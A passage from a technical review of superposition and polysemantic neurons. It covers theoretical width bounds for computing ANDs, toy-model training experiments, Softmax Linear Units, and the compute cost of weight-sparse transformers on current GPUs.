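At realistic sizes, the eighth power cancels the saving. For 1,000 features, the natural logarithm is 6.9, and its eighth power is about 5 million. Even with a tolerance of 1, which is as large as the signal itself, the formula gives ten times as many neurons as there are pairs. At that tolerance, the two designs need the same number of neurons at about 10,000 features. With a more useful tolerance of 0.1, the formula's width is a hundred times greater, and the two designs match at about 400,000 features. These figures set the unknown constant factor to 1. The estimate of 40,000 neurons suggests that the design can do much better than the proof guarantees, at least when very few features are active. But the theorem only describes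 how the width grows, so we can't use it to calculate how much a layer of a given size would save.

It also assumes that each input feature has its own dimension. If the inputs are in superposition, their interference adds to the error. For this case, Hänni and colleagues' single-layer theorem gives a width of order √*d*/*ε*², leaving out logarithmic factors. Their abstract gives $d^{2/3}$, the rate they prove for deep networks. For a million features, √*d* is 1,000 and $d^{2/3}$ is 10,000. Deep networks are harder because each layer passes its errors on to the next, where they can grow exponentially. To reduce the interference, the proof adds a layer after each AND layer.

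A further theorem shows that the AND of every pair of features can be read even from a layer with random, untrained weights, if the layer is wide enough. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. This makes it more plausible that training could find such a solution, since the ANDs are available from the start. It also means that an AND may be readable from a layer even though the network never uses it. Hänni and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that every feature found in a trained network plays a part in its computation.

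### How few weights can do the job

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, look for the limit of any such scheme. They consider a network that has to compute a list of *d′* ANDs, each with a fixed place in the output. The same network design must be able to compute any such list, given the right weights.

Their lower bound comes from counting. Three ANDs can appear in the output in six different orders. Two copies of a network with identical weights behave identically, so each order needs its own setting of the weights. Distinguishing six settings takes at least log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. For *d′* ANDs there are *d′*! orders, so the weights must contain about *d′* log₂ *d′* bits. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the number of weights has to grow at the same rate. A layer that receives *m* numbers and has *m* neurons has *m*² weights.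 A network with a fixed number of such layers therefore needs a width of at least order

$$m \sim \sqrt{d' \log d'}$$

This limit holds for any choice of activation function or connections. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that give wrong answers on a fixed share of inputs, provided that share is below half. They choose lists whose correct outputs differ on so many inputs that one list can't be mistaken for another despite the errors.

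Storing *d′* outputs when only a few are on takes a width of order log *d′*, so computing them takes exponentially more width than storing them. For a million outputs, log *d′* is about 14 and $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$ is about 3,700, before constant factors.

Adler and Shavit also construct an error-free network that comes close to the limit, with a width of order $\sqrt{d'} \log d'$ and a fixed number of layers. In the simplest case, they assign each AND its own random set of neurons and send both of its input features there. The neurons add the two features and subtract 1, and the next step averages over the set. The construction handles features separately if they appear in more than $d'^{1/4}$ ANDs (about 32 when there are a million ANDs), because they would otherwise cause too much interference.

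The construction assumes that at most two input features are on. Extending it to *k* active features multiplies the width by a factor of order $k 2^k \log d$. With ten active features, $k 2^k$ alone is about 10,000. So for realistic numbers of active features, this construction falls far short of what the counting argument allows.

For large enough *d*, Hänni and colleagues' width of log⁸ *d* is below Adler and Shavit's lower limit on width, but the two results don't conflict. Adler and Shavit's limit on weights applies to any network, but their limit on width follows only if each layer has as many inputs as neurons. Hänni and colleagues' layer can be narrower because it sits between two large tables of weights, one that connects all *d* features to the neurons and one that reads out the ANDs.

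The counting argument limits what a design can do across a whole family of tasks, but Adler and Shavit note that it gives no bound for any particular function. For example, "all pairwise ANDs in alphabetical order" takes one line to specify, however many pairs there are. Shi and colleagues likewise state the gap between storing and computing only for specified families of tasks. A trained language model computes one function, so the bound doesn't directly apply to it. Adler and Shavit suggest that the bound may apply to the architecture before training, since the same architecture could be trained as an English model or a Mandarin one, but they don't prove this. The bound is also weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, and inside a network it may not matter.

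*Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy version of the all-pairs task, cites the gap as evidence that models are likely to face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible. That pressure depends on each neuron requiring a lot of compute, which in turn depends on how a designer wires the neurons.

### A million ANDs

Suppose a layer has to compute a million particular pairwise ANDs of a million features, so that each feature appears in two ANDs on average. The most direct design uses one neuron per AND and wires it densely, with a weight for every feature, which takes 10¹² weights. Only two weights per neuron are nonzero, but ordinary dense arithmetic multiplies by the zeros too.

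The second design also has one neuron per AND but keeps only the three nonzero weights each neuron needs: a 1 for each of its two features and a bias of −1. In the third, ANDs share neurons. The table gives the width of a shared layer under both Adler and Shavit's lower bound and their construction. It uses natural logarithms, sets all constant factors to 1 and counts a single layer with as many inputs as neurons.

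| Design | Neurons | Weights | Operations per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per AND, dense wiring | 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² |
| One neuron per AND, three weights each | 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6 million |
| Shared neurons, lower bound | about 3,700 | 14 million | 28 million |
| Shared neurons, known construction | about 14,000 | 190 million | 380 million |

The shared construction has about 70 times fewer neurons than the dense design and takes about 5,000 times less arithmetic. It also has far fewer neurons than the sparse design, but it has more weights and takes more arithmetic.

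The table ignores constant factors, so the difference between 3 million and 14 million weights may not mean much. Counting bits gives a firmer comparison. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs of features, so specifying an ordered list of a million pairs takes about 39 million bits. If a network can compute any such list without error, its weights must hold at least that much information, whether or not it shares neurons. In the sparse design, the weights always have the same values, so the only information needed is which two features each neuron reads. Each feature's number takes 20 bits, so the million ANDs take 40 million bits. This is within a few per cent of the minimum, so sharing neurons could hardly reduce the number of bits further.

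Adler and Shavit's bounds suggest that sharing saves neurons and dense arithmetic, but few or no parameters compared with sparse wiring, though they do not state this result. The 40,000-neuron layer for 1,000 features is consistent with this. It has about 2 million connections to its inputs, while 499,500 dedicated neurons with two connections each have 1 million. Reading one AND from the shared layer also takes about 100 weights instead of one.

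The inference has two weak points. First, current chips run this kind of sparse wiring slowly, so a design with less arithmetic may still take longer to train. Second, an AND depends on only two features, which is the best case for sparse wiring. If each new feature depended on 200 others, a dedicated neuron would need about 200 weights, and a million of them would have as many weights as the shared construction in the table. Sharing might still not save parameters in that case, because there are many more ways to choose 200 features than two, which raises the minimum number of parameters for every design. But the case for sparse dedicated neurons depends on how many inputs real features need, which we can't learn from the ANDs.

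### Does training find such solutions?

A theoretical construction shows that weights with certain properties exist, but not whether training finds them. The first small network that seemed to settle that question turned out to be misleading.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs and add the result to the input. The network was a test case for a method of splitting a network's weights into meaningful parts. If each neuron served only one input, the best the network could do seemed to be to handle 50 inputs perfectly and ignore the ReLUs of the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this baseline, as if 50 neurons were computing 100 functions. The researchers already doubted that this was superposition in the usual sense, because they suspected that the solution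 depended too little on the inputs being sparse, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the set-up. The network carries its 100 inputs past the neurons as a list of 1,000 numbers, with a fixed random direction for each input, and reads them back along the same directions. These directions overlap slightly, so each reading also contains small amounts of the other inputs. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling some of this leakage. In effect, the training target for the neurons is not ReLU(*x*) but

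$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the table *M* contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this explanation by changing *M*. When they set it to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. The baseline handles half the inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. An ignored input is positive half the time, and its square then averages ⅓, so ignoring it gives an average loss of ⅙. Averaged over all inputs, the baseline's loss is about 0.083. When the researchers replaced *M* with small random numbers, the network's advantage returned, and up to a point it grew with the size of those numbers. A network trained with the leakage also fell back to the baseline as soon as they continued its training without the leakage.

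These tests make it very likely that the advantage came from the leakage, although the details remain unclear. Bhagat and colleagues built a set of weights from *M* alone that also beat the baseline, but its loss was higher than the trained network's.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then got the opposite result by changing the loss. They removed the path around the neurons, so there was no leakage to cancel, and made each input active 2% of the time. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it handled all 100 inputs about equally well.

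This is because higher powers penalise large errors more heavily. The square of one error of 1 is 1, and the squares of ten errors of 0.3 add up to 0.9, so squared error barely distinguishes the two cases. With fourth powers the totals are 1 and about 0.08, so spreading the error gives a much lower loss. The researchers tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and each one produced the even solution. Measured by the fourth power, the better of two baselines without sharing had about 26 times the loss of the trained network.

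The trained network resembles Hänni and colleagues' construction. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. To check that these sets identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons. The strongest output was always the second input's. They also replaced the network's weights with a simple formula that used only the pattern of sets and three adjustable numbers, and the loss rose by just 13%.

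The resemblance is not exact, because this network computes ReLUs of continuous inputs, not ANDs. The researchers also trained a network with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons. It spread its error evenly too, but they didn't check whether it worked the same way.

Some other evidence suggests that training finds such solutions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe work by Gibson (2026), who found similar sets of neurons in a small network trained to identify which of its inputs were active. Adler and Shavit designed a technique that gives each AND a random set of neurons, and they report that it was later found in small networks after ordinary training. All of these networks are tiny, and their tasks are far simpler than predicting text.

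The trained 50-neuron network has half as many neurons as a dense network with a dedicated neuron for each of the 100 inputs, and 10,000 weights instead of 20,000. But a dedicated neuron needs only one connection in and one out for this task, so a sparse dedicated network would need only 200 weights. The shared network's sets of neurons account for about 550 connections on the input side alone. The dedicated network would also be exact, whereas the shared one systematically shrinks its outputs to about 81% of their correct value, which limits interference.

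Language models are trained with a third loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token, so it's unclear whether they behave more like the network that ignored half its inputs or the one that shared its neurons.

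## Is all polysemanticity efficient, or is some of it an accident of training?

The explanations so far mostly treat shared neurons as a response to having too few neurons. In Scherlis and colleagues' analysis of capacity, for instance, features share dimensions only where sharing lowers the loss. But small networks often mix features even when they have plenty of spare neurons, so scarcity can't be the only cause. This kind of sharing saves no compute, and removing it might not hurt performance.

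### How two features end up in one neuron by chance

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, trace some polysemantic neurons to the random weights a network starts with. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report by members of the same group, explains how this happens. Before training, some neurons happen to respond slightly more to a given feature than others, and training amplifies these differences. If the same neuron happens to respond most to both dogs and airplanes, it can end up representing both, even if other neurons stay unused.

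The researchers studied this in a model much like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It turns *d* feature values into *m* activations and reconstructs the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx)$. There are three changes. The model has no biases, the training data contains only one feature at a time, and a penalty of strength *λ* discourages large activations. The loss is

$$L=\sum_i\Big[(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2+\lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_1\Big]$$

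The first term pushes each feature's direction towards length 1, and the second pushes apart directions with a positive overlap. The third is the penalty, where $\lVert W_i\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of feature *i*'s weights. Training then goes through three stages:

1. Each feature starts with a random weight for every neuron. Any two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/*m*.
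2. The first term of the loss makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. Weights above the threshold $\lambda/(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. If *λ* is 0.01 and the squared length is 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.5 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As the squared length approaches 1, the threshold rises, until each feature has only one weight left.
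3. If two features have the same strongest neuron and their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and nothing separates them.

In the last case, the neuron's activation is about 1 for dogs and about −1 for airplanes. Two dedicated neurons would give the same loss, so training doesn't push the network from one arrangement to the other.

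There are about *d*²/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/*m* chance of the same strongest neuron and then a ½ chance of opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

$$\frac{d^2}{4m}$$

The researchers trained models with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons roughly followed this formula, which gives 64 for the narrowest models and four for the widest.

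According to the report, collisions can occur until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, so it is unrealistic to eliminate them by widening the network. Most collisions disappear at much smaller widths, though. Each neuron with a collision holds two features, so the formula implies that about *d*/2*m* of the features are affected, where *d* is the number of features and *m* is the number of neurons. That is half of the features when there are as many neurons as features, but only 5% when there are ten times as many neurons. With 100,000 features, a million neurons would give about 95,000 features a neuron of their own, but avoiding the last few collisions would take billions of neurons.

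These collisions don't reduce the arithmetic, because a dense network still computes the idle neurons. They could still help someone who wants a smaller network, because about 64 of the 256 neurons in the model should end up with no feature, and one could delete those after training.

### Would this happen in a language model?

One weakness of the experiment is that its training data never contains two features at once. If a dog and an airplane appear in the same input, their activations cancel and the model misses both. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were active independently. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test this.

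Collisions between rare features add little error, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. Two dedicated neurons would avoid even that small error, so there is some pressure to separate the features. We can't tell from the experiment whether such weak pressure would be enough to separate them.

The penalty on activations is another weakness, since it is uncommon in practice. Without it, any rotation of the feature directions would work equally well in this model, so individual neurons would have no special role. But according to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues later showed that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

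The collisions also depend on activations that can be negative. If a ReLU follows the neuron, as in a simple feed-forward block, the neuron can't use positive values for dogs and negative ones for airplanes. The preliminary report suggests that features can also share a neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context and the rest of the network can tell from the context which one is present. This is closer to the case of cars and dogs in InceptionV1, but the main experiment didn't test it.

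### Networks that perform equally well with and without shared neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, did put a ReLU on the neurons. They generated 512 artificial features, each active on one input in 64 with a random strength between 0 and 1, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random table of weights compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers. The network was trained to recover the original features from these 64 numbers using one layer of neurons. The researchers could vary the number of neurons without changing the task.

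To measure how monosemantic a neuron is, they turned on one feature at a time at full strength and recorded the neuron's activation. If $h(F_j)$ is the activation for feature *j*, the measure is

$$r=\frac{\max_j h(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,\,h(F_j))}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds with 1 to one feature, 0.25 to another and 0 to the rest has an *r* of 0.8. The researchers counted a neuron as monosemantic if *r* was above 0.999.

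They first trained networks with 1,024 neurons, twice as many as there were features, and varied only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. All the networks reached practically the same loss, but the number of monosemantic neurons varied widely. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two each. The remaining four had neurons with an *r* between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and the researchers couldn't work out what these neurons were computing.

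So in this task, dedicated neurons work at least as well as heavily shared ones. The networks still differed after the loss had stopped falling, and the researchers weakly believe that they had settled into separate minima, with no path between them along which the loss stays as low. If so, longer training wouldn't separate the features.

### Starting with negative biases

The monosemantic neurons in these networks had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias helps a monosemantic neuron because the 64 inputs mix all 512 features, so a weak signal for one feature is more likely to be interference from others. The negative bias keeps the neuron from activating on these weak signals. In one network that Jermyn and colleagues examined, the monosemantic neurons didn't activate until their feature reached a strength of about 0.4.

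The researchers used this observation to steer training by lowering all initial biases by 1, so that no neuron fired at first. A network in which no neuron fires can't learn, so they also applied a small, steady pull on the biases towards zero. Once the biases had risen far enough, neurons began to fire and the network began to learn. The researchers removed the pull for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, and their loss was comparable to that of networks trained without these changes.

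A penalty on activations gave similar results, although the same kind of penalty produces collisions in the model of Lecomte and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the ReLU on the neurons, which prevents features from sharing a neuron by using opposite signs. The same kind of penalty can therefore promote or prevent polysemanticity, depending on the activation function.

Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of polysemantic neurons. There were 33 with 32 inputs, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. Together they slightly raised the output for every feature in proportion to its apparent strength, which improves the estimate because a weak signal could still be real. They don't let the layer represent more features, so some polysemantic neurons are useful without being a response to a shortage of neurons.

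Monosemantic neurons became less common when more than about 16 features were active at once, and almost none remained at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, by contrast, features shared neurons more as they became rarer. The two results are compatible because the networks had different limits. The earlier networks had too few neurons, and rare features could share them with little loss. Jermyn and colleagues' networks had plenty of neurons but a compressed input, and they could no longer recover individual features accurately from it when too many were active.

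The researchers obtained similar results when some features were much more common than others, and on a second task, in which the network had to produce a different random mixture of the features. On a third task, in which the network had to output the absolute value of each feature, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss. Producing those networks reliably required starting with negative biases and using either a high learning rate or a slower pull on the biases. A very slow pull requires very long training runs, so monosemantic neurons may increase training compute even when they don't increase the final loss.

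### What happens when neurons are scarce

A language model probably has more features than neurons, so the most relevant results are those for narrower layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks of many widths on the first task, with and without negative initial biases:

| Number of neurons | Loss with negative initial biases, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
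| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

The negative biases made the networks more monosemantic. The researchers conclude that this can be done without increasing the loss, even with fewer neurons than features. Their results support this for the narrowest networks, but not quite for those with 256 to 512 neurons. They weakly believe that networks share neurons between features because they have too few, and that dedicated neurons are the more natural solution when there are enough.

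Widening the layer lowered the loss until there were more neurons than features, then helped little. Each neuron has 64 input weights and 512 output weights, so going from 512 to 1,024 neurons doubles the arithmetic. Someone who wanted the lowest loss for a given amount of compute would probably stop near 512 neurons. At that width, the more monosemantic networks performed slightly worse, so dedicated neurons avoid hurting performance only in a network that is already wider than its performance justifies.

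Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the compute used by the extra neurons by removing randomly chosen connections before training. Removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that dense layers performed better for the same compute. This is a harsh test of sparse wiring because the random compression spreads each feature over all 64 input numbers, so a neuron that loses connections also loses information about its feature. In the sparse design for computing a million ANDs, by contrast, each neuron kept exactly the connections it needed. The experiment shows that random wiring is a poor choice for this task, but a network that learned which connections to keep might do better.

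### An attempt with language models

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to reduce polysemanticity in full language models by changing the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function, GeLU, which is a smooth relative of the ReLU, with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger numbers. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its share preserves a strong activation in a single neuron but shrinks one that is spread over several. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The researchers hoped this would encourage the network to put each feature in its own neuron.

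With this change alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The loss was greater in larger models. If the ratio holds, a SoLU model would need about 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters to match an ordinary one, and training it on the same number of tokens would take more compute by the same factor. This would only partly reduce polysemanticity.

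The researchers then followed the SoLU with a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a list of activations to a standard size. This restored performance. In models from 10 million to about 50 billion parameters, the loss matched that of ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

To see whether the neurons were still easier to interpret, some of the researchers judged 600 of them without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at text passages that activated it strongly, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% in the ordinary versions. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the shares were 42% and 33%. The researchers judged 60 neurons per model,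 so the gap in the largest model is about five neurons and could be due to chance.

These figures could mean that about a quarter of the neurons in the smaller models had been hard to interpret for no good reason, or that the LayerNorm after SoLU hid some of the superposition. SoLU shrinks the activations of a feature spread over many neurons, but when no stronger feature is present, the LayerNorm scales them back up. Later layers can then use the feature as before, while someone who looks only at strong activations before the LayerNorm misses it. The researchers wrote that superposition may have been "smuggled through" in this way.

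They checked this with a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One researcher sorted about a thousand examples of text that activated it to different degrees. Far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. He knew which examples were which, so his judgement may have been biased, but the effect was large.

The researchers also later became more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron's strong activations can all have the same meaning even if its weaker ones don't, especially in a network designed to produce clean strong activations. The rise from 35% to 60% therefore doesn't show that a quarter of the neurons became monosemantic.

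The models got worse when spreading features over neurons became harder, and recovered when the LayerNorm made it possible again. Elhage and colleagues regard this as circumstantial evidence for superposition. It suggests that at least some of the sharing in real language models improves performance. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers originally added the LayerNorm to make training work better, and better training may explain part of the recovery.

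### How much sharing could one remove for free?

In Jermyn and colleagues' widest networks, nearly all polysemanticity is an accident of training, except in the small group of neurons that adjust every output. No experiment on language models has removed a known amount of polysemanticity without affecting performance, and SoLU may have moved features instead of separating them.

The toy results can't simply carry over, because they are clearest when neurons outnumber features. When features outnumber neurons, some features have to share a neuron or go unrepresented. Chance can then affect which features share, but not whether any do. Even which features share doesn't seem entirely random. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that some patterns of interference between unrelated features recur in separately trained language models.

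To measure the accidental share, researchers would have to identify the cause of each neuron's mixed responses. A neuron that responds to cats and cars looks the same whether the cause is superposition, a rotation or a collision at the start of training. Shi and colleagues describe a measure that compares a shared arrangement with the best arrangement of perpendicular directions in a layer of the same width. This works in a toy model, but in a trained language model the features are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them first.

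Polysemantic neurons are also hard to count. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a neuron for several concepts may contain the same word. For example, a neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank" rather than representing two concepts. Earlier studies of polysemanticity, including the work on collisions, didn't check for this.

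A polysemantic neuron is wasteful only if a less polysemantic network could reach the same loss with the same compute, so even a perfect count wouldn't be enough. Jermyn and colleagues could look for such networks by training many small ones with known features, but for a large language model, each attempt would require another expensive training run. Lecomte and colleagues call for measuring this tradeoff between performance and polysemanticity, and the preliminary report leaves open whether most polysemanticity in real networks is accidental.

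A test that needs less compute might be possible on individual neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes duplicating a polysemantic neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, so that the network's output stays the same, then adding a little noise to the incoming weights and continuing training in the hope that each copy takes over one of the features. The paper suggests this as a repair, but it could also help diagnose the cause. If the copies separate and the loss falls, the features probably shared a neuron for lack of space. If they separate but the loss stays the same, the sharing was probably an accident. The test would need a control, because continued training and an extra neuron can lower the loss by themselves.

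## What does it cost to train a network whose neurons are not shared?

The most obvious way to stop features from sharing neurons is to add neurons until each feature can have its own. For example, a feed-forward block in a dense language model might receive 4,096 numbers for each token, have 16,384 neurons and output 4,096 numbers. It would then have 2 × 4,096 × 16,384 weights, or about 134 million. If it had to give each of a million features its own neuron, it would need about 8.2 billion weights, 61 times as many.

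The features would still share the 4,096 channels, which are the positions in the list of numbers that blocks pass to one another. If each feature also had its own channel, the block would have 2 × 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 2 trillion weights, about 15,000 times the original number. In a dense network, the arithmetic per token grows by the same factor.

These figures depend on the assumed number of features, which nobody knows. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites reports of up to 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. With that many, the two factors would be about 2,000 and 17 million. But if a million is the total number of features in a model with 32 such blocks, and each feature needs a neuron in only one of them, then each block needs about 31,000 neurons, less than twice as many as it has. Depending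 on the assumption, widening a dense network takes either fairly little extra compute or too much to be practical.

The calculation also counts every possible connection. If each of the million neurons needed only 134 connections, the block would have no more nonzero weights than the original. That could make dedicated neurons practical, depending on whether training can find such a network and how much compute the missing connections still use.

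### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Their models are small transformers that predict Python code, typically with eight layers and 2,048 channels. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights by absolute value in each table and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. Training therefore determines which connections survive, whereas Jermyn and colleagues removed connections at random before training.

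The networks started dense and became sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest ones, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero at the end. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, so the network has less opportunity to spread a feature over many of them. The researchers also set three quarters of the activations to zero at each point in the network.

To test whether the networks were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task while everything else was fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by its number of nonzero weights. At a given task loss, the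 circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code.

Some circuits are small enough to draw in full. The circuit for quotation marks, for example, has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, then copies the second neuron's value to the place where the string ends.

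Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause an error. It did, and long lists caused errors in dense models of similar capability too.

Sparser networks had smaller circuits but a higher loss. Adding neurons and channels while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, because it gave more freedom in where to place connections. The sparse design for computing a million ANDs used the same freedom, because all its information was in which features were connected to each neuron. Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

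### A multiplier of 100 to 1,000

Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable capability. This matches Bereska and Gavves's guess that networks with one concept per neuron would need orders of magnitude more compute. But the range is broad and comes from one family of small models, and Gao and colleagues don't estimate how much each cause contributes to it. Later papers mostly repeat the figure instead of measuring it again.

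One possible cause of the extra compute is that a sparse network needs more nonzero weights than a dense one to reach the same loss. Faster software couldn't fix this, because the problem would come from sparsity itself. Another is that computers also multiply by the weights that are zero. A third is that sparse networks are hard to train, so training doesn't find the best weights for a given pattern of connections.

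The published range reveals little about how much compute sparsity itself requires, because it is consistent with all three of the following cases. Suppose a sparse model and a dense model reach the same loss on the same number of tokens, and the sparse one takes 1,000 times the compute because it has 1,000 times as many weights in total. If 1 in 1,000 of its weights is nonzero, the two models have the same number of nonzero weights, so the extra compute all goes to weights that are zero, and sparsity itself requires none. If the compute multiplier is only 100 at that sparsity, the sparse model needs a tenth as many nonzero weights as the dense one. If the multiplier is 1,000 and 1 in 100 weights is nonzero, it needs ten times as many.

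Much of the multiplier could therefore come from arithmetic on zeros, which makes no difference to the output.

### Why the hardware computes the zeros

Companies train language models on graphics processors (GPUs), which get most of their speed from circuits that multiply dense tables of numbers. In Nvidia's H100, these circuits, called Tensor Cores, perform about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, according to figures that Gao and colleagues cite. The rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion.

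Tensor Cores work on rectangular tiles of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a tile of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights among its 32,768 entries. Practically no tile is empty, so the chip has to process them all.

A program can instead use the general-purpose part of the chip and multiply only by the nonzero weights. That part is about 16 times slower, so this could save time once fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below about 1%, because scattered numbers also take longer to fetch from memory. With 0.1% of the weights nonzero, the speedup would be about sixtyfold in theory, or perhaps tenfold if we extrapolate from the 1% threshold.

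Tensor Cores can save some work when the zeros follow a regular pattern. On recent Nvidia chips, they can skip half of the weights if every group of four contains at least two zeros. *SlideSparse* (2026) measured the speedup on an A100, an older chip that supports this, using layers with the dimensions of the small open model Llama 3.2 1B. The sparse layers ran 1.16 times as fast as dense ones with 64 tokens at a time and about twice as fast with 8,192. Skipping half of the weights can at most double the speed, so this method captures little of the potential saving when 99.9% of the weights are zero.

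The nonzero weights can also be grouped into blocks. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested layers that combine a compact dense part with a sparse part in which 5% of the weights are nonzero. Scattered nonzero weights were far slower than dense arithmetic. With randomly generated weights in blocks of 16 by 16, the layers ran 1.49 times as fast as ordinary dense layers, and with blocks of 64 by 64 they ran 2.33 times as fast. But a block of 64 by 64 connects 64 neurons to the same 64 inputs, which conflicts with the aim of giving each neuron only the connections that its own feature needs. The test also measured only speed, not how much the blocks would raise a model's loss.

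Software for scattered weights is improving, though mainly for small workloads. *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu, 2026) presents a layer that stores and multiplies only the nonzero weights. On a consumer graphics card, with 99% of the weights at zero and four inputs at a time, a single large layer ran about eight times as fast as a dense one. But GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained more slowly with sparse layers in its feed-forward blocks. With 99% of those blocks' weights at zero, each training step took 71 milliseconds, compared with 40 for the dense model, although training used a third less memory.

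The sparse GPT-2 also performed much worse, with its loss rising from about 3.4 to 4.9, as calculated from the perplexities that Badour and colleagues report. They kept the network's width fixed, so nothing made up for the missing weights. A fair test of sparsity would involve widening the network until the losses matched, which would make each step even slower.

Idle neurons are also hard to skip. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues trained models in which over 99% of the feed-forward activations were zero (*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, 2026). Software written to skip the zeros sped up training by at most 21.9%, even though feed-forward blocks account for over 80% of the arithmetic in larger models.

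Gao and colleagues argue that even with new chips, weight-sparse networks can't match dense ones in operations per chip. A dense chip can pass numbers along short, fixed routes and reuse each number many times. A chip for scattered weights needs wiring that can connect any number to any arithmetic unit, and this wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic. They don't estimate how far short sparse networks would fall on a chip designed for them.

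### Why training is harder to speed up than use

Training a network requires dense computation even when nearly all its weights are zero, because any weight may become nonzero at the next step. The positions of the zeros are fixed only once training ends.

A training step has three parts that take about the same amount of arithmetic in a dense network. The first computes the network's output, the second works backwards to find how each activation affected the loss, and the third calculates how to change each weight. The first two multiply by the weights, so they can skip missing connections, whose weights are zero. The third multiplies activations by error signals, and it has to include the missing connections because the training method checks which of them would have become large enough to keep.

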